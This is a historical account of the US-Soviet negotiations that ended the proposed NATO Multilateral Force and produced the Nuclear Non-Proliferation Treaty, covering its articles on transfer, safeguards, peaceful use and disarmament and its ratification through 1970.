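The plan for a Multilateral Force began with European doubts about American protection. Soviet long-range missiles had made the United States itself vulnerable, which, according to the Wilson Center, damaged the credibility of its promise to defend Europe. By 1960 the United States kept thousands of nuclear warheads in Western Europe, but only the president could release them. In December 1960 Secretary of State Christian Herter recommended that Washington commit five submarines with 80 Polaris ballistic missiles to a force run by NATO, according to Kustnetsov's *The Multilateral Force debates*.

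After a tense debate with Admiral Hyman Rickover, the head of the navy's nuclear-propulsion programme, Kennedy decided not to invite foreign crews aboard American nuclear submarines. He kept the idea of a multilateral force but switched to surface vessels in February 1963. Max Frankel of the New York Times later set out the details in a mock obituary of the MLF, which NATO's *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT* (2018) reprints. Four or more allies would share the cost of about $5 billion for 25 ships with 200 Polaris missiles, with the United States and West Germany each paying 40 per cent. According to The Press' 1963 report *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals*, the vessels were expected to be redesigned cargo ships, which NATO or a consortium of its members would own along with the missiles.

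Each crew would come from several navies, so that no government could withdraw a ship or use it alone. The missiles could be fired only if the American president and at least two other participating leaders ordered it, though nobody had yet worked out the procedure. Every version of the plan that Washington proposed included an American veto.

The US Navy tried out multinational crews on a destroyer, USS Claude V. Ricketts, from June 1964 to the end of 1965, according to doc.surf's *Multilateral force*. The trial could show whether such crews could run a warship, but it could not settle who would decide to fire a nuclear missile, which was what worried Moscow.

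### What West Germany would get for its money

McNamara told Kennedy in February 1963 that eight more countries could have nuclear weapons within ten years. Both superpowers worried most about West Germany, which was rich, exposed to Soviet missiles and next door to France, a new nuclear power. American officials argued that a share in a NATO force would give the West Germans a voice in nuclear decisions and remove their reason to build a bomb. In January 1963 France kept Britain out of the Common Market and signed a treaty of cooperation with West Germany. Washington feared that France and West Germany might secretly cooperate on nuclear weapons, and campaigned harder for the MLF.

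The Soviets objected that a fleet with German officers and German money would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons from the start, and that the American veto might not last. When Rusk showed Dobrynin a draft treaty in April 1963, the ambassador predicted that West Germany would first try to replace unanimity with majority decisions, "and thus eliminate the US veto". Alberque (2017) quotes the exchange from the American record in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*.

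Some evidence supported Dobrynin's view. The West German defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, openly talked of persuading the Americans to give up any special veto once the fleet was operating, as The Harvard Crimson's *Germany and MLF* reported in March 1964. Some supporters of a united Europe, including Jean Monnet, hoped that the MLF would eventually become a European force.

The American argument also left open whether the veto was permanent. If it was, it was hard to see what West Germany would get for paying 40 per cent of the cost beyond consultation, which NATO could provide without any ships. If the veto was temporary, the plan would slowly lead to the German share in nuclear control that it was meant to prevent. American officials could leave this vague while they sought German support, but Moscow wanted a treaty that settled the question.

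### How sincere the two sides were

The Soviets did fear a German bomb, but the evidence suggests Khrushchev objected less to the MLF than his diplomats did. On 2 October 1963 his government told its Warsaw Pact allies that it would not oppose NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements as long as a nonproliferation agreement bound West Germany. The Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, protested and wanted any treaty to ban multilateral forces by name. East Germany asked Moscow to at least keep up its public opposition for propaganda. Within weeks Gromyko warned Kennedy and Rusk of "dire consequences" and offered to sign a treaty if they dropped the MLF.

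After Khrushchev's fall in October 1964, Gomułka told his party's central committee that Khrushchev had "truly believed" the fleet would not change the balance of forces. On this view, the fleet might even help prevent a West German national force, because American influence would restrain Bonn, whereas a West German alliance with France could be more dangerous. Gomułka had quarrelled with Khrushchev and was defending his removal, so he had reason to make Khrushchev look soft. But the Soviet message of October 1963 supports his account. The Soviet attack on the MLF was therefore partly a tactic for dividing NATO and holding the Warsaw Pact together, at least until the new Soviet leaders, Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, took a harder line.

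American motives were mixed too. Washington wanted to prevent a German bomb, but it also hoped to discourage France from building its own nuclear force and eventually to talk Britain out of the one it had. Frankel reported that Kennedy liked the MLF more as a way to revive the alliance than for its military merits. According to Time, military officials in Washington did not really believe in the fleet. Because its value was political and depended on whether the allies wanted it, Washington could give it up more easily than Soviet leaders may have assumed.

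### Two conditions that excluded each other

The superpowers had been negotiating over wording since March 1962, when Rusk proposed to Gromyko in Geneva a joint declaration based on the previous year's Irish resolution. Gromyko replied that a promise not to relinquish control could still allow German forces under NATO command to be armed with nuclear weapons. In May 1963 Moscow proposed banning the transfer of nuclear weapons to national or "group international control", as well as "permanent or temporary, or even incidental access" to them. The State Department's history *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* attributes the disagreement to different readings of what the Irish resolution permitted. The Americans held that creating a force under their veto would not transfer control of the weapons, while the Soviet side held that any German share in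 the force was a form of access.

China mattered less to this dispute than one might expect. West Germany wanted China to join any agreement, but in September 1963 Gromyko told Rusk and the British foreign secretary that an agreement would be worthwhile without China or France. West Germany's other condition was harder to meet. Its foreign minister, Gerhard Schröder, said that his country could promise not to acquire nuclear weapons only after the MLF was set up.

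In April 1964 President Johnson decided to keep working for the MLF and to try to conclude the negotiations by the end of the year. To get round the MLF, William Foster, the head of ACDA, suggested in May offering Moscow an alternative treaty that would leave out transfer and only forbid non-nuclear countries to manufacture nuclear weapons. ACDA also pointed out that the MLF might fail in its main purpose without such a treaty, because if India, Israel or Sweden started to build a bomb, West Germany would feel that it had accepted second-class status by joining the fleet.

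### How Washington let the fleet go

The MLF was meant to unite the NATO allies, but they disagreed about it. De Gaulle opposed it because it would strengthen American leadership of NATO and draw West Germany away from France. Britain had supported it, but disliked the change to surface ships and suspected West German influence behind it. West German Chancellor Ludwig Erhard made matters worse in the autumn of 1964 by saying that Bonn and Washington could go ahead alone if the others would not join. That was close to what the Soviet Union had been warning about, and Johnson advised him against it.

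Harold Wilson's new Labour government proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force (ANF) in place of the Multilateral Force. It would combine most of Britain's V-bombers, Britain's Polaris submarines, at least as many American submarines, a smaller mixed-crew surface fleet for the non-nuclear allies, and any forces France chose to contribute. Johnson saw that any plan that suited the British would be unacceptable to the West Germans, and vice versa. The West German politician Franz Josef Strauss joked that the ANF had torpedoed the Multilateral Force, though neither fleet ever came into being.

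On 17 December 1964 Johnson approved guidance telling American officials not to press the allies to agree to the MLF. He had the classified guidance leaked to the press so that Moscow and the MLF's supporters in the State Department would know that he had stopped pushing for it. He had not cancelled the fleet, but it had advanced mainly because Washington was pushing it, and few allies besides West Germany were eager to take over the effort. Some State Department officials, including the under-secretary George Ball, went on promoting it for months.

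A month later Johnson received the report of the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which he had appointed after the Chinese test and which was chaired by Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense. The members had disagreed at first, but the *Gilpatrick Committee Report* (1965) concluded unanimously that preventing the further spread of nuclear weapons was clearly in the American interest, despite the difficult decisions it would require. It recommended formal multilateral agreements, pressure on individual countries and restraint in America's own policies. The committee was responding directly to officials who doubted that the spread could be stopped without giving up too much.

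The committee left open whether a treaty should allow a force like the MLF, according to the Wilson Center's summary of the *Memorandum of Conversation between Secretary of State Rusk* and the West German ambassador (1965). Rusk told the ambassador in July 1965 that the US government would not publish the committee's report or show it to other governments. The report strengthened the case for putting a treaty first, but Johnson had already stopped pushing for the MLF when he received it. Arms Control Wonk's *The Gilpatric Committee Report* (2009) calls it an important document that got little notice and even less respect.

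### The drafts of August and September 1965

The United States submitted its first public draft treaty on 17 August 1965 to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which it co-chaired with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union sent its own draft to the UN General Assembly on 24 September. In October it also proposed an Assembly resolution that spelled out its demands in more detail. The table compares these texts with the articles the two powers eventually agreed on.

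| Term | American draft, August 1965 | Soviet texts, September and October 1965 | Final Articles I and II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | No transfer into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state, directly or through an alliance | No transfer to non-nuclear states "in any manner", including through groups of states or alliances | No transfer "to any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly |
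| Control | No increase in the number of states and organisations with "independent power to use" nuclear weapons | No right for non-nuclear states to take part in control or use | No transfer of control over the weapons, directly or indirectly |
| Access | No separate ban | No right to take part in ownership or, in the October text, in possession or emplacement | No separate ban |

The key words in the American draft were "national" and "independent". West Germany could have part-owned the ships and missiles and supplied some of the crews, because an American veto meant that neither it nor the fleet had independent power to fire. Without the veto, the fleet would have broken the rule by adding one more organisation with that power. But because the draft limited the total number of nuclear powers, it seems to have left room for a future European federation that absorbed Britain or France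 and took over its weapons, since the federation would have replaced an existing nuclear power.

The Soviet texts focused on the right to participate and would have ruled out the MLF with or without a veto. Their wording was also broad enough to cover NATO's existing arrangements, under which West German crews trained to deliver American warheads kept on allied soil in wartime. Spurgeon Keeny, who handled arms control on the National Security Council staff, told Bundy in October 1965 that he would read the language as a ban on those arrangements unless there was a clear understanding to the contrary. He also saw a possible bargain in which Moscow would drop that language if Washington gave up the MLF. Later that month Rusk asked Dobrynin whether the draft was aimed at what NATO was already doing. Dobrynin said it was aimed only at proliferation, an encouraging but ambiguous answer.

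In November the General Assembly set aside both superpowers' proposed resolutions and adopted one from the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee, by 93 votes to none with five abstentions. Resolution 2028 called for a treaty without "any loop-holes" that would allow the spread of nuclear weapons "directly or indirectly". Rusk quoted it to argue for a quick agreement, and Kosygin quoted it in a letter to Johnson in January 1966 to attack the MLF and the ANF.

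### Consultation instead of ships

At a meeting of NATO defence ministers that began on 31 May 1965, McNamara proposed a substitute for the fleet: a special committee on how the allies should consult about nuclear weapons. *A nuclear education*, an article on the proposal's origins, traces it to a gradual change of view among American officials, who concluded that some of NATO's worst tensions came from how little the allies knew about the American arsenal and its intended uses. The United States could address that problem by giving the allies information and a part in planning, without sharing ownership of a warhead.

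The committee began work that November. West Germany sat with the United States, Britain, Italy and Turkey in one of its groups, which met in Washington in February 1966 to discuss the Soviet threat, the forces available and the likely results of a nuclear war. American officials called this approach "software", as opposed to the "hardware" of the MLF and ANF. In December 1966 NATO made the arrangement permanent as the Nuclear Planning Group, which first met the following April.

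Moscow also objected to the "software" alternative, a NATO committee for nuclear consultation. Gromyko said in December 1965 that a committee could "camouflage" West German access to nuclear weapons, and American officials could not tell whether he believed it or was trying to divide NATO. The objection faded over the next six months, and in June 1966 Dobrynin told Foster that neither the present arrangements nor fuller consultation concerned his government. Soviet diplomats probably cared more about the MLF, since they never dropped their complaint about it but gave this one up fairly easily.

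Johnson and Erhard met in Washington in December 1965 and issued a communiqué that did not mention the fleet. Frankel declared the fleet dead, which was slightly premature, since in late August 1966 Foster was still urging the president to tell Erhard plainly that a hardware solution was no longer possible. When Johnson and Erhard met again on 26 September, Erhard said that "nobody was expecting a hardware solution any longer", provided the German people knew what voice they would have in nuclear strategy.

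### The New York talks

By then, Rusk and Gromyko had begun to negotiate in New York. At their meeting on 22 September, Gromyko asked whether plans for the MLF or anything like it still existed. If they did not, and Washington accepted a ban on direct and indirect spread, the Soviet Union "would be fully satisfied", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1966). Rusk promised that the United States would not transfer nuclear weapons to non-nuclear countries or let anyone but its president order their use, but he avoided a direct answer about the MLF. The Soviet record, which the Wilson Center published as *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966), adds that he said he himself did not know whether the plans still existed.

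Both ministers thought time was short. Rusk described some countries as "seven months pregnant" with nuclear weapons, and Gromyko had noticed that India was attaching more conditions to a treaty than it had a year earlier. But the next day, the Soviet delegation publicly accused the United States of leaving loopholes for West Germany. American officials felt betrayed, and Rusk protested when he met Gromyko again on 24 September.

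The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 24 September describes the three versions of Article I that the two men had before them that evening. The main difficulty was whether to forbid transfer *through* alliances or *to* them. The earlier text said "through", which treated NATO as a channel by which a weapon might reach West Germany. The Soviet side wanted "to", because otherwise NATO itself might own the weapons and West Germany would have access to them as a member. Gromyko used three teacups to illustrate the point.

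Foster admitted that the Soviet version agreed with American law, but thought its wording politically unwise. According to the Soviet record, he said it would "rub salt in the wound" by openly banning the MLF just as Erhard was giving it up. He therefore favoured the third version, which would forbid transfer "to any recipient whatsoever". This covered the MLF without naming it, because an alliance is a recipient. Gromyko objected that this wording seemed to prohibit a country from transferring weapons to itself.

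The ministers also narrowed the subject by setting aside how allies decide to go to war and what would happen once a war had begun, at which point, Rusk said, "all bets were off". Gromyko said he was not raising consultation, because a treaty should list what it prohibited and not what it allowed. But when Rusk asked whether the three Polaris submarines that Washington had assigned to NATO would violate the treaty, Gromyko replied that he did not know and that it was too early to discuss existing arrangements.

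A joint working group under Foster and the Soviet disarmament negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, produced a text by 30 September. The Soviet members dropped their proposed bans on "participation", "access", training and the "emplacement" of weapons on allied territory. The Americans accepted that the treaty would forbid a force like the MLF or the ANF. On 10 October Gromyko confirmed to Rusk that the draft would not ban consultation, but he reserved the right to raise it separately.

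### What Articles I and II forbid, and what they leave out

Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and forbids them to help non-nuclear-weapon states make or acquire such weapons. Article II forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to receive, make or otherwise acquire the weapons, to receive control over them, or to seek or receive help in making them. A NATO fleet that owned nuclear warheads would break both articles, even with an American veto, because the alliance would receive the warheads and its non-nuclear members would share in them.

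Rusk told Johnson on 15 October that the wording would not disturb existing arrangements, stop NATO from setting up a planning committee, or prevent the United States from assigning more weapons to the alliance. He said it would even permit a multilateral force that included non-nuclear states, so long as the force did not own the warheads. A jointly owned fleet carrying only American-owned warheads might therefore have been legal on Rusk's reading, although by then nobody wanted to build one. Johnson doubted that there was "one chance in a hundred" that Moscow would accept the deal, but he approved the text.

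American weapons could stay in Europe because Articles I and II regulate transfer and control and do not mention where a country keeps its own weapons. Handing warheads to allied crews in wartime rests on a weaker argument, that the treaty would no longer apply once a general war had begun. Rusk and Gromyko had left war out of their discussion, but the articles contain no such exception. In 2015 Russia accused NATO of violating both articles by training allied forces to use nuclear weapons. Alberque, who was working at NATO when he wrote his history, replies that the two superpowers shaped the text to fit these arrangements. The Soviet record supports him on consultation. On stationing, Gromyko avoided Rusk's direct question about existing forces, so the evidence is that Soviet negotiators withdrew their proposed ban on emplacement. The Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation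 Treaty's Gordian Knot* treats the legality of nuclear sharing as still in dispute, and Russia now has a similar arrangement with Belarus.

The articles do not mention a federated Europe either. Rusk assured Johnson that such a state could inherit the nuclear status of Britain or France if either joined it. Soviet negotiators had objected to that possibility in June 1966, but the final text did not address it. The omission mattered to Monnet and other supporters of European unity, and Moscow gave up little by accepting it while no such federation was in prospect.

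The United States gave up the MLF, the ANF and any later version in which allies would own warheads together. Most of its allies had already rejected these plans, so it conceded less in September 1966 than it would have when Harriman went to Moscow in 1963. The Soviet Union gave up using the treaty to attack NATO's existing nuclear arrangements, which it had little prospect of removing. In return it got a promise that West Germany would not gain control of nuclear weapons in peacetime. West Germany, which took no part in the New York talks, lost both the proposed fleet and the chance to bargain for one by offering to renounce nuclear weapons.

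Foster and the Soviet side kept refining the text in November, and by December the two governments had agreed on all of it except the article on safeguards.

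## The joint US–Soviet draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1967–1968

The missing article on safeguards took another thirteen months. Meanwhile, the two governments also had to win over the states that would be giving up nuclear weapons, none of which had taken part in the New York talks. They did this mainly through the disarmament committee in Geneva, which they permanently co-chaired.

### Two chairmen in Geneva

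The Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee had five Western members, five from the Soviet bloc and eight non-aligned: Brazil, Burma, Egypt (then called the United Arab Republic), Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. France, one of the Western five, left its seat empty. Timerbaev (1999), who served in the Soviet delegation, writes in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* that the joint chairmen, Foster and Roshchin, or their deputies agreed on a text in private and then presented it to the other members.

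The American and Soviet negotiators drafted in English. The Soviet delegation chose not to insist on equal use of Russian, because that would have slowed the talks, and translated each agreed passage for Moscow afterwards. The negotiators worked "ad referendum", so nothing they agreed bound their governments until the capitals approved it. A diplomat could therefore try out wording that his own government might reject.

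The committee worked by consensus, so in principle any member could have blocked the treaty. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, Roshchin said in the late summer of 1967 that the committee could not endorse a treaty without unanimity, but that the co-chairs could submit the text to the UN General Assembly themselves, with an account of the debate. In March 1968, when other members would not let the draft into the committee's report, the co-chairs attached it as an annex.

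The other delegations had some reason to feel used. ACDA (2025) admits in its once-classified history of the negotiations that many grew resentful in the autumn of 1967, when they sat in Geneva with little to negotiate. The co-chairs then left the members' written proposals out of the committee's December report to keep the General Assembly from debating the treaty too early.

### The Euratom dispute

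Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, consisted of Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany, and ran its own system of nuclear inspection. Its members did not want a second set of inspectors from the IAEA, who might come from Eastern Europe and might steal industrial secrets. West Germany and Italy also feared a commercial disadvantage, because France, as a nuclear-weapon state, would be exempt from the inspections its five partners had to accept.

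Moscow saw Euratom inspection as West Germany's allies checking West Germany. The Soviet diplomat Yuli Vorontsov held out no hope that his government would let NATO members control one another, according to an American record of the conversation published by the National Security Archive. American officials had their own reasons for preferring the IAEA. Rusk said in a television interview that other groups of states might also want to form small "families" that inspected themselves. ACDA hoped that IAEA inspectors would reduce suspicion between countries such as Egypt and Israel, and that they would get into Eastern Europe. But Washington had supported Euratom for a decade as a step towards European unity, and it could not easily tell its allies to give the system up.

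The United States first tried to gain time. In January 1967 it proposed that non-nuclear states accept IAEA safeguards "as soon as practicable", which Moscow considered too weak and Euratom too strong. In March it suggested that the IAEA verify Euratom's system, and that full IAEA safeguards apply automatically if the two organisations had not agreed within three years. The Euratom countries refused the automatic clause, which diplomats called the "guillotine", and the Americans dropped it. On 25 April Roshchin rejected the revised version as well, because he could not accept Euratom safeguards in the treaty even if the IAEA verified them.

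Some weeks later, Timerbaev suggested the idea that broke the deadlock while he and a Soviet colleague were riding a mountain railway above Lake Geneva with two Americans, one of them George Bunn, ACDA's lawyer. He proposed that the treaty require non-nuclear states to make an agreement with the IAEA, either individually or together with other states, without specifying how the inspection work would be divided. Euratom's members could then negotiate as a group although the treaty did not mention Euratom. The Soviet delegation had found a precedent in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the new agreement for a nuclear-free Latin America, which allowed "multilateral or bilateral agreements" with the IAEA. It helped that neither superpower had written that treaty. This is Timerbaev's own account and it reflects well on him, but he quotes Bunn's memoir, which gives him the same credit.

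### Identical drafts, with a gap

By June 1967 the negotiators had most of the other articles, and Foster told Roshchin that he was ready to submit a partial draft. Moscow did not reply for almost two months, apparently because of the Arab-Israeli war that month. American forces were also fighting a government in Vietnam that Moscow armed. When President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in late June, Kosygin would not discuss reducing those arms shipments, and he saw no chance of disarmament while the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East went on. Both men nevertheless told reporters that they wanted a nonproliferation treaty. The treaty was easier to pursue in wartime than arms limitation because it did not require either power to give up a weapon.

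On 24 August 1967 the two delegations submitted separate but identical drafts, in which Article III had a heading but no text. According to Timerbaev, Moscow insisted on separate papers because it was not politically ready to present an unfinished treaty jointly with Washington.

A week later Roshchin gave Foster a full text of Article III that used the new formula. To help win approval for it in both capitals, the delegations presented it in Washington as Roshchin's plan and in Moscow as Foster's. This nearly went wrong when Llewellyn Thompson, by then the American ambassador in Moscow, discussed the text with Gromyko and each man attributed it to the other side.

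The allies were harder to persuade. At the end of September Foster's deputy, Adrian Fisher, told his superiors that they had to decide whether a special arrangement for Euratom was worth wrecking the treaty. On 4 October the United States told NATO that it would accept the Soviet draft but would ask for changes. Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, complained to Rusk that the idea of verifying Euratom's own inspections was being neglected. ACDA believed that some of Brandt's colleagues in the government were using safeguards to block the treaty. Those colleagues tried to win Euratom's support for an amendment that the Soviet Union would never have accepted, but they failed when Italy declined to join them at the last minute.

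The Euratom states agreed instead on five principles, and on 2 November the Americans offered Moscow a revised text that took account of them. It applied safeguards to nuclear material rather than whole facilities and made clear that each state would negotiate its agreement with the IAEA. Roshchin hesitated for ten weeks. In December two senior State Department officials suggested settling for an article that encouraged safeguards but did not require them. ACDA objected that Congress expected mandatory safeguards, and that retreating after so much effort might overshadow the treaty.

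That month Johnson tried to answer the complaint of discrimination by offering to open American nuclear plants to IAEA inspectors, except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union refused to accept inspectors on its own territory.

Roshchin gave way on 15 January 1968, after making sure that Washington would offer nothing better. In return he asked Fisher to repeat in public that safeguards under an agreement with the IAEA could not conceivably be anything but IAEA safeguards. Three days later the two delegations submitted complete drafts, again separate and identical. Article III provides that:

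- each non-nuclear-weapon state must accept safeguards, under an agreement with the IAEA, on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities;
- no member may export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material;
- safeguards must not hamper economic development or peaceful nuclear trade;
- states may make their agreements with the IAEA individually or together with others, and must bring them into force within eighteen months of starting to negotiate.

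Unlike the IAEA's older rules, Article III covered even material that a non-nuclear member produced without foreign help. But it did not cover material for military uses other than explosives, such as fuel for a submarine's reactor.

The compromise postponed part of the dispute. The treaty named only the IAEA, as Moscow wanted, and let the Euratom countries negotiate as a bloc, but it did not say how much the IAEA's inspectors would see for themselves. Gromyko had complained in the autumn that they might only check Euratom's papers, which seemed to be what the Germans wanted. The safeguards negotiations with the Euratom countries were slow, and Timerbaev dates the start of IAEA safeguards there to 1978.

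### What the non-nuclear states asked for

Many governments feared that the treaty would stop them from developing nuclear industry as well as nuclear weapons. To reassure them, the Americans accepted a short Soviet draft in May 1967 that became the basis of Article IV. The article affirms the "inalienable right" of all members to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as they comply with Articles I and II. The co-chairs expanded it after proposals from Mexico, and the final version also requires members to facilitate the exchange of equipment, materials and information, with due consideration for developing regions. Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, went further and proposed that the nuclear powers sell fissile material below the market price and pay part of the proceeds into a UN fund for poor countries, but neither superpower would agree.

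The right to peaceful use allows a state to do much of the work needed to build a bomb. In 1968 American experts told the Australian government, which was reluctant to give up its nuclear option, that it could enrich uranium and stockpile fissile material under safeguards without breaking Article II. Building a prototype explosive device would clearly violate the article.

Brazil and India wanted to keep the right to make nuclear explosives for civil engineering, such as digging canals. The co-chairs refused because they saw no technical difference between such a device and a weapon. Under Article V, nuclear-weapon states would instead carry out peaceful explosions for others at a low price that excluded research costs.

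The pledge on disarmament was at first only a statement of intention in the preamble. India wanted the nuclear powers to stop producing fissile material for weapons, Sweden pressed for parallel talks on such a halt and on a complete test ban, and Romania wanted a commitment to nuclear disarmament as soon as possible. In the autumn of 1967, after a Mexican proposal, the co-chairs moved the pledge into the body of the treaty, and in 1968 they added an explicit mention of nuclear disarmament at Sweden's request. Article VI commits every member "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. It specifies no weapon, number or deadline. In May 1968 Moscow proposed adding an obligation to negotiate a complete ban on nuclear weapons, and Washington proposed adding limits on strategic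 missiles, but each rejected the other's proposal.

The non-nuclear states had more success with the treaty's duration. In 1965 both superpowers had proposed an indefinite treaty that members could leave if their supreme interests were in danger. Italy and Japan suggested also letting members leave if disarmament had made no progress within five years, and Italy later asked for a fixed term. The Americans proposed a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty should continue. The Soviets accepted this in January 1968 but deleted a clause that would have let any member leave after the conference. The treaty would also be reviewed at a conference after five years. Sweden secured further reviews every five years if a majority asked for them, and Britain had the reviews extended to the aims in the preamble.

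The co-chairs turned down several other demands:

- India wanted international controls on all members, including the nuclear powers.
- West Germany, Romania and Spain wanted reviews every five years without a vote.
- West Germany, Italy and Spain wanted the treaty to take effect only once countries with advanced nuclear industries had ratified it. The co-chairs kept a simple count, the three depositary governments (the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union) and forty others.
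- Brazil and Romania wanted to make withdrawal simpler. A member that leaves must still explain its reasons, and the Security Council may discuss them.
- Brazil wanted the nuclear powers to pay savings from disarmament into a fund for developing countries.

People who work on the treaty often call it a grand bargain, in which most states gave up nuclear weapons in return for civil technology and disarmament. Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015), in *H-Diplo/ISSF Forum on Andreas Wenger, Roland Popp (eds.)*, doubt that either superpower took its side of the bargain very seriously. They cite the historian Dane Swango, who finds that Article IV required little of the United States beyond the nuclear assistance it was already giving. The Geneva record supports their view on Article VI, since both powers refused every measurable commitment. The 25-year limit was a more solid concession, because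 the nuclear powers had to renew their disarmament pledge at the 1995 conference to get the treaty extended indefinitely.

### Bonn, Rome and Bucharest

Each superpower also had to deal with reluctant allies. The Americans had negotiated Articles I and II without showing their allies the wording, and when the West Germans learned of it, Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger attacked Foster personally in public. After several months of talks, Bonn accepted the text together with written American interpretations that protected NATO's nuclear arrangements and the idea of a future European federation. Foster handed the interpretations to Roshchin on 28 April 1967. Moscow replied that unilateral interpretations did not bind it, but did not openly dispute them, so West Germany could rely on the American reading. ACDA thought a Soviet rejection would have wrecked the treaty, and American diplomats persuaded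 the Germans not to press Moscow for an answer.

West Germany also feared that the treaty would raise the standing of East Germany, which it did not recognise. The Americans agreed to state that an unrecognised government would gain no new status by signing. Italy worried mostly about supply and competition. The Americans persuaded it to drop its conditions for the treaty's entry into force, and privately confirmed that the treaty would not stop the United States from providing fuel for a nuclear-powered Italian warship.

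Romania was Moscow's one difficult ally. It objected to the articles on disarmament, peaceful use and safeguards, and wanted stronger security guarantees. Timerbaev recalls that the Soviet delegation knew the Romanians were telling Western diplomats what happened in meetings of the socialist countries, so it told the Romanians less. The committee finished debating the January draft in the third week of February 1968, but the Soviet delegation had no instructions to submit a revised version until 10 March, apparently because Moscow was making a last attempt to win the Romanians over. The delay is hard to reconcile with Timerbaev's claim that Moscow paid no attention to its friction with Romania.

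The Soviet effort failed, as did an American one when the Romanian deputy foreign minister visited Washington that March at Romania's request. Romania published its amendments in Geneva but decided not to delay the treaty. On 11 March 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted the revised text, with the Swedish and British amendments, as a single joint draft. China had already called the January version a landmark in American-Soviet collusion against it.

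### The General Assembly

Washington and Moscow wanted the treaty open for signature before non-nuclear states held their own conference on the subject, which the two governments had managed to postpone from March to August 1968. On 1 May they asked the General Assembly to endorse the draft. Two weeks later their delegations estimated that only 60 to 80 of the 124 members would vote for the resolution as it stood.

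The United States and the Soviet Union then agreed privately on what they called "cosmetic changes". They resisted any general reopening of the text but adjusted the articles on peaceful use and peaceful explosions to suit Mexico and Yugoslavia, and added a reference to the UN Charter's rule against the use of force. They also asked the Assembly to "commend" the treaty rather than endorse it. Twenty more countries became sponsors, including Italy and thirteen Latin American states.

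Many African governments resented American pressure to support a treaty that South Africa, which was close to being able to build a bomb, did not intend to sign. Washington sent experts to South Africa, which agreed to vote for the resolution without promising to join the treaty. Israel also voted in favour without promising to join. Its foreign minister, Abba Eban, told Rusk that his country could not make 25-year commitments while its hostile neighbours had Soviet support. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 12 June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against, and Brazil, France and India were among those that abstained. The French delegate said that his country would not sign the treaty but would behave as if it had.

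### Resolution 255 and India

India had particular reason to ask how a country that renounced nuclear weapons would be protected, because it had fought a border war with China in 1962 and China tested its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967. In February 1967 the Soviet Union gave the Indian government a draft declaration that a nuclear attack on a non-nuclear state would require action by the Security Council. India passed the draft to Washington with its own alternatives. Rusk preferred a Security Council resolution to a declaration. He worried that a firm promise could bring the United States into a nuclear war with the Soviet Union if Moscow took China's side against India.

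The two powers also failed to agree on a promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states. Kosygin had proposed in 1966 that the promise cover only states with no nuclear weapons on their territory, which would have excluded West Germany. Washington wanted it to cover all non-nuclear members of the treaty except any that joined an attack supported by a nuclear power. They could not agree because Moscow would not treat countries that hosted American weapons the same as countries that hosted none.

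The Security Council adopted Resolution 255 on 19 June 1968 by ten votes to none, with India, Algeria, Brazil, France and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution recognises that if a non-nuclear state were attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons, the Council, and above all its nuclear-armed permanent members, would have to act immediately. It also welcomes declarations by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union that they would seek help, through the Council, for any non-nuclear member of the treaty attacked or threatened in this way.

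According to ACDA itself, the resolution and declarations added nothing to what the UN Charter already required. Any permanent member could veto Council action, so India would have depended on Washington and Moscow agreeing in a crisis with China. American diplomats had instructions not to offer "blanket protection" or accept new legal obligations. The declarations also promised help only to parties to the treaty, whereas the Charter protects every UN member. Still, a stronger text might not have persuaded India to sign. An Indian cabinet committee had decided on 18 April not to sign the treaty as it stood, and the Americans attributed the decision to domestic politics.

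### Signature, Czechoslovakia and entry into force

The treaty opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 1 July 1968, and 62 countries, including Romania, signed that day. The Euratom countries waited for the European Commission's approval, and Canada and Sweden, which favoured the treaty, needed more time. At the ceremony in Washington, Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would soon begin talks on limiting their strategic missiles. He also promised, as Bonn had asked, that the United States would honour its existing alliances.

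Johnson hoped the Senate would approve the treaty before its August recess, but it had not voted when Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August. Many senators did not want to approve an agreement with Moscow after the invasion, and Richard Nixon, the Republican candidate for president, called for a delay. Congress adjourned in October without a vote. The missile talks, which Moscow had proposed to open in Geneva on 30 September, did not begin either.

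Private contact continued after the invasion. On 16 September Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, gave Ambassador Dobrynin a list of principles for the missile talks. One was that limits on the two powers' own forces would make their efforts to restrain other countries more credible. Moscow accepted the principles, adding one word and some points of its own.

The Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 15 on 13 March 1969, after the new president, Nixon, asked for its consent. Roshchin had told Foster privately that the Soviet Union would not complete its ratification until West Germany had ratified, but both superpowers ratified on 24 November 1969, four days before West Germany signed. The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970, and Squassoni (2021), in *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 57 members by the end of that year. France and China did not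 join until 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel never have.

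## Soviet hints of a strike on China and the American answer, 1969–1973

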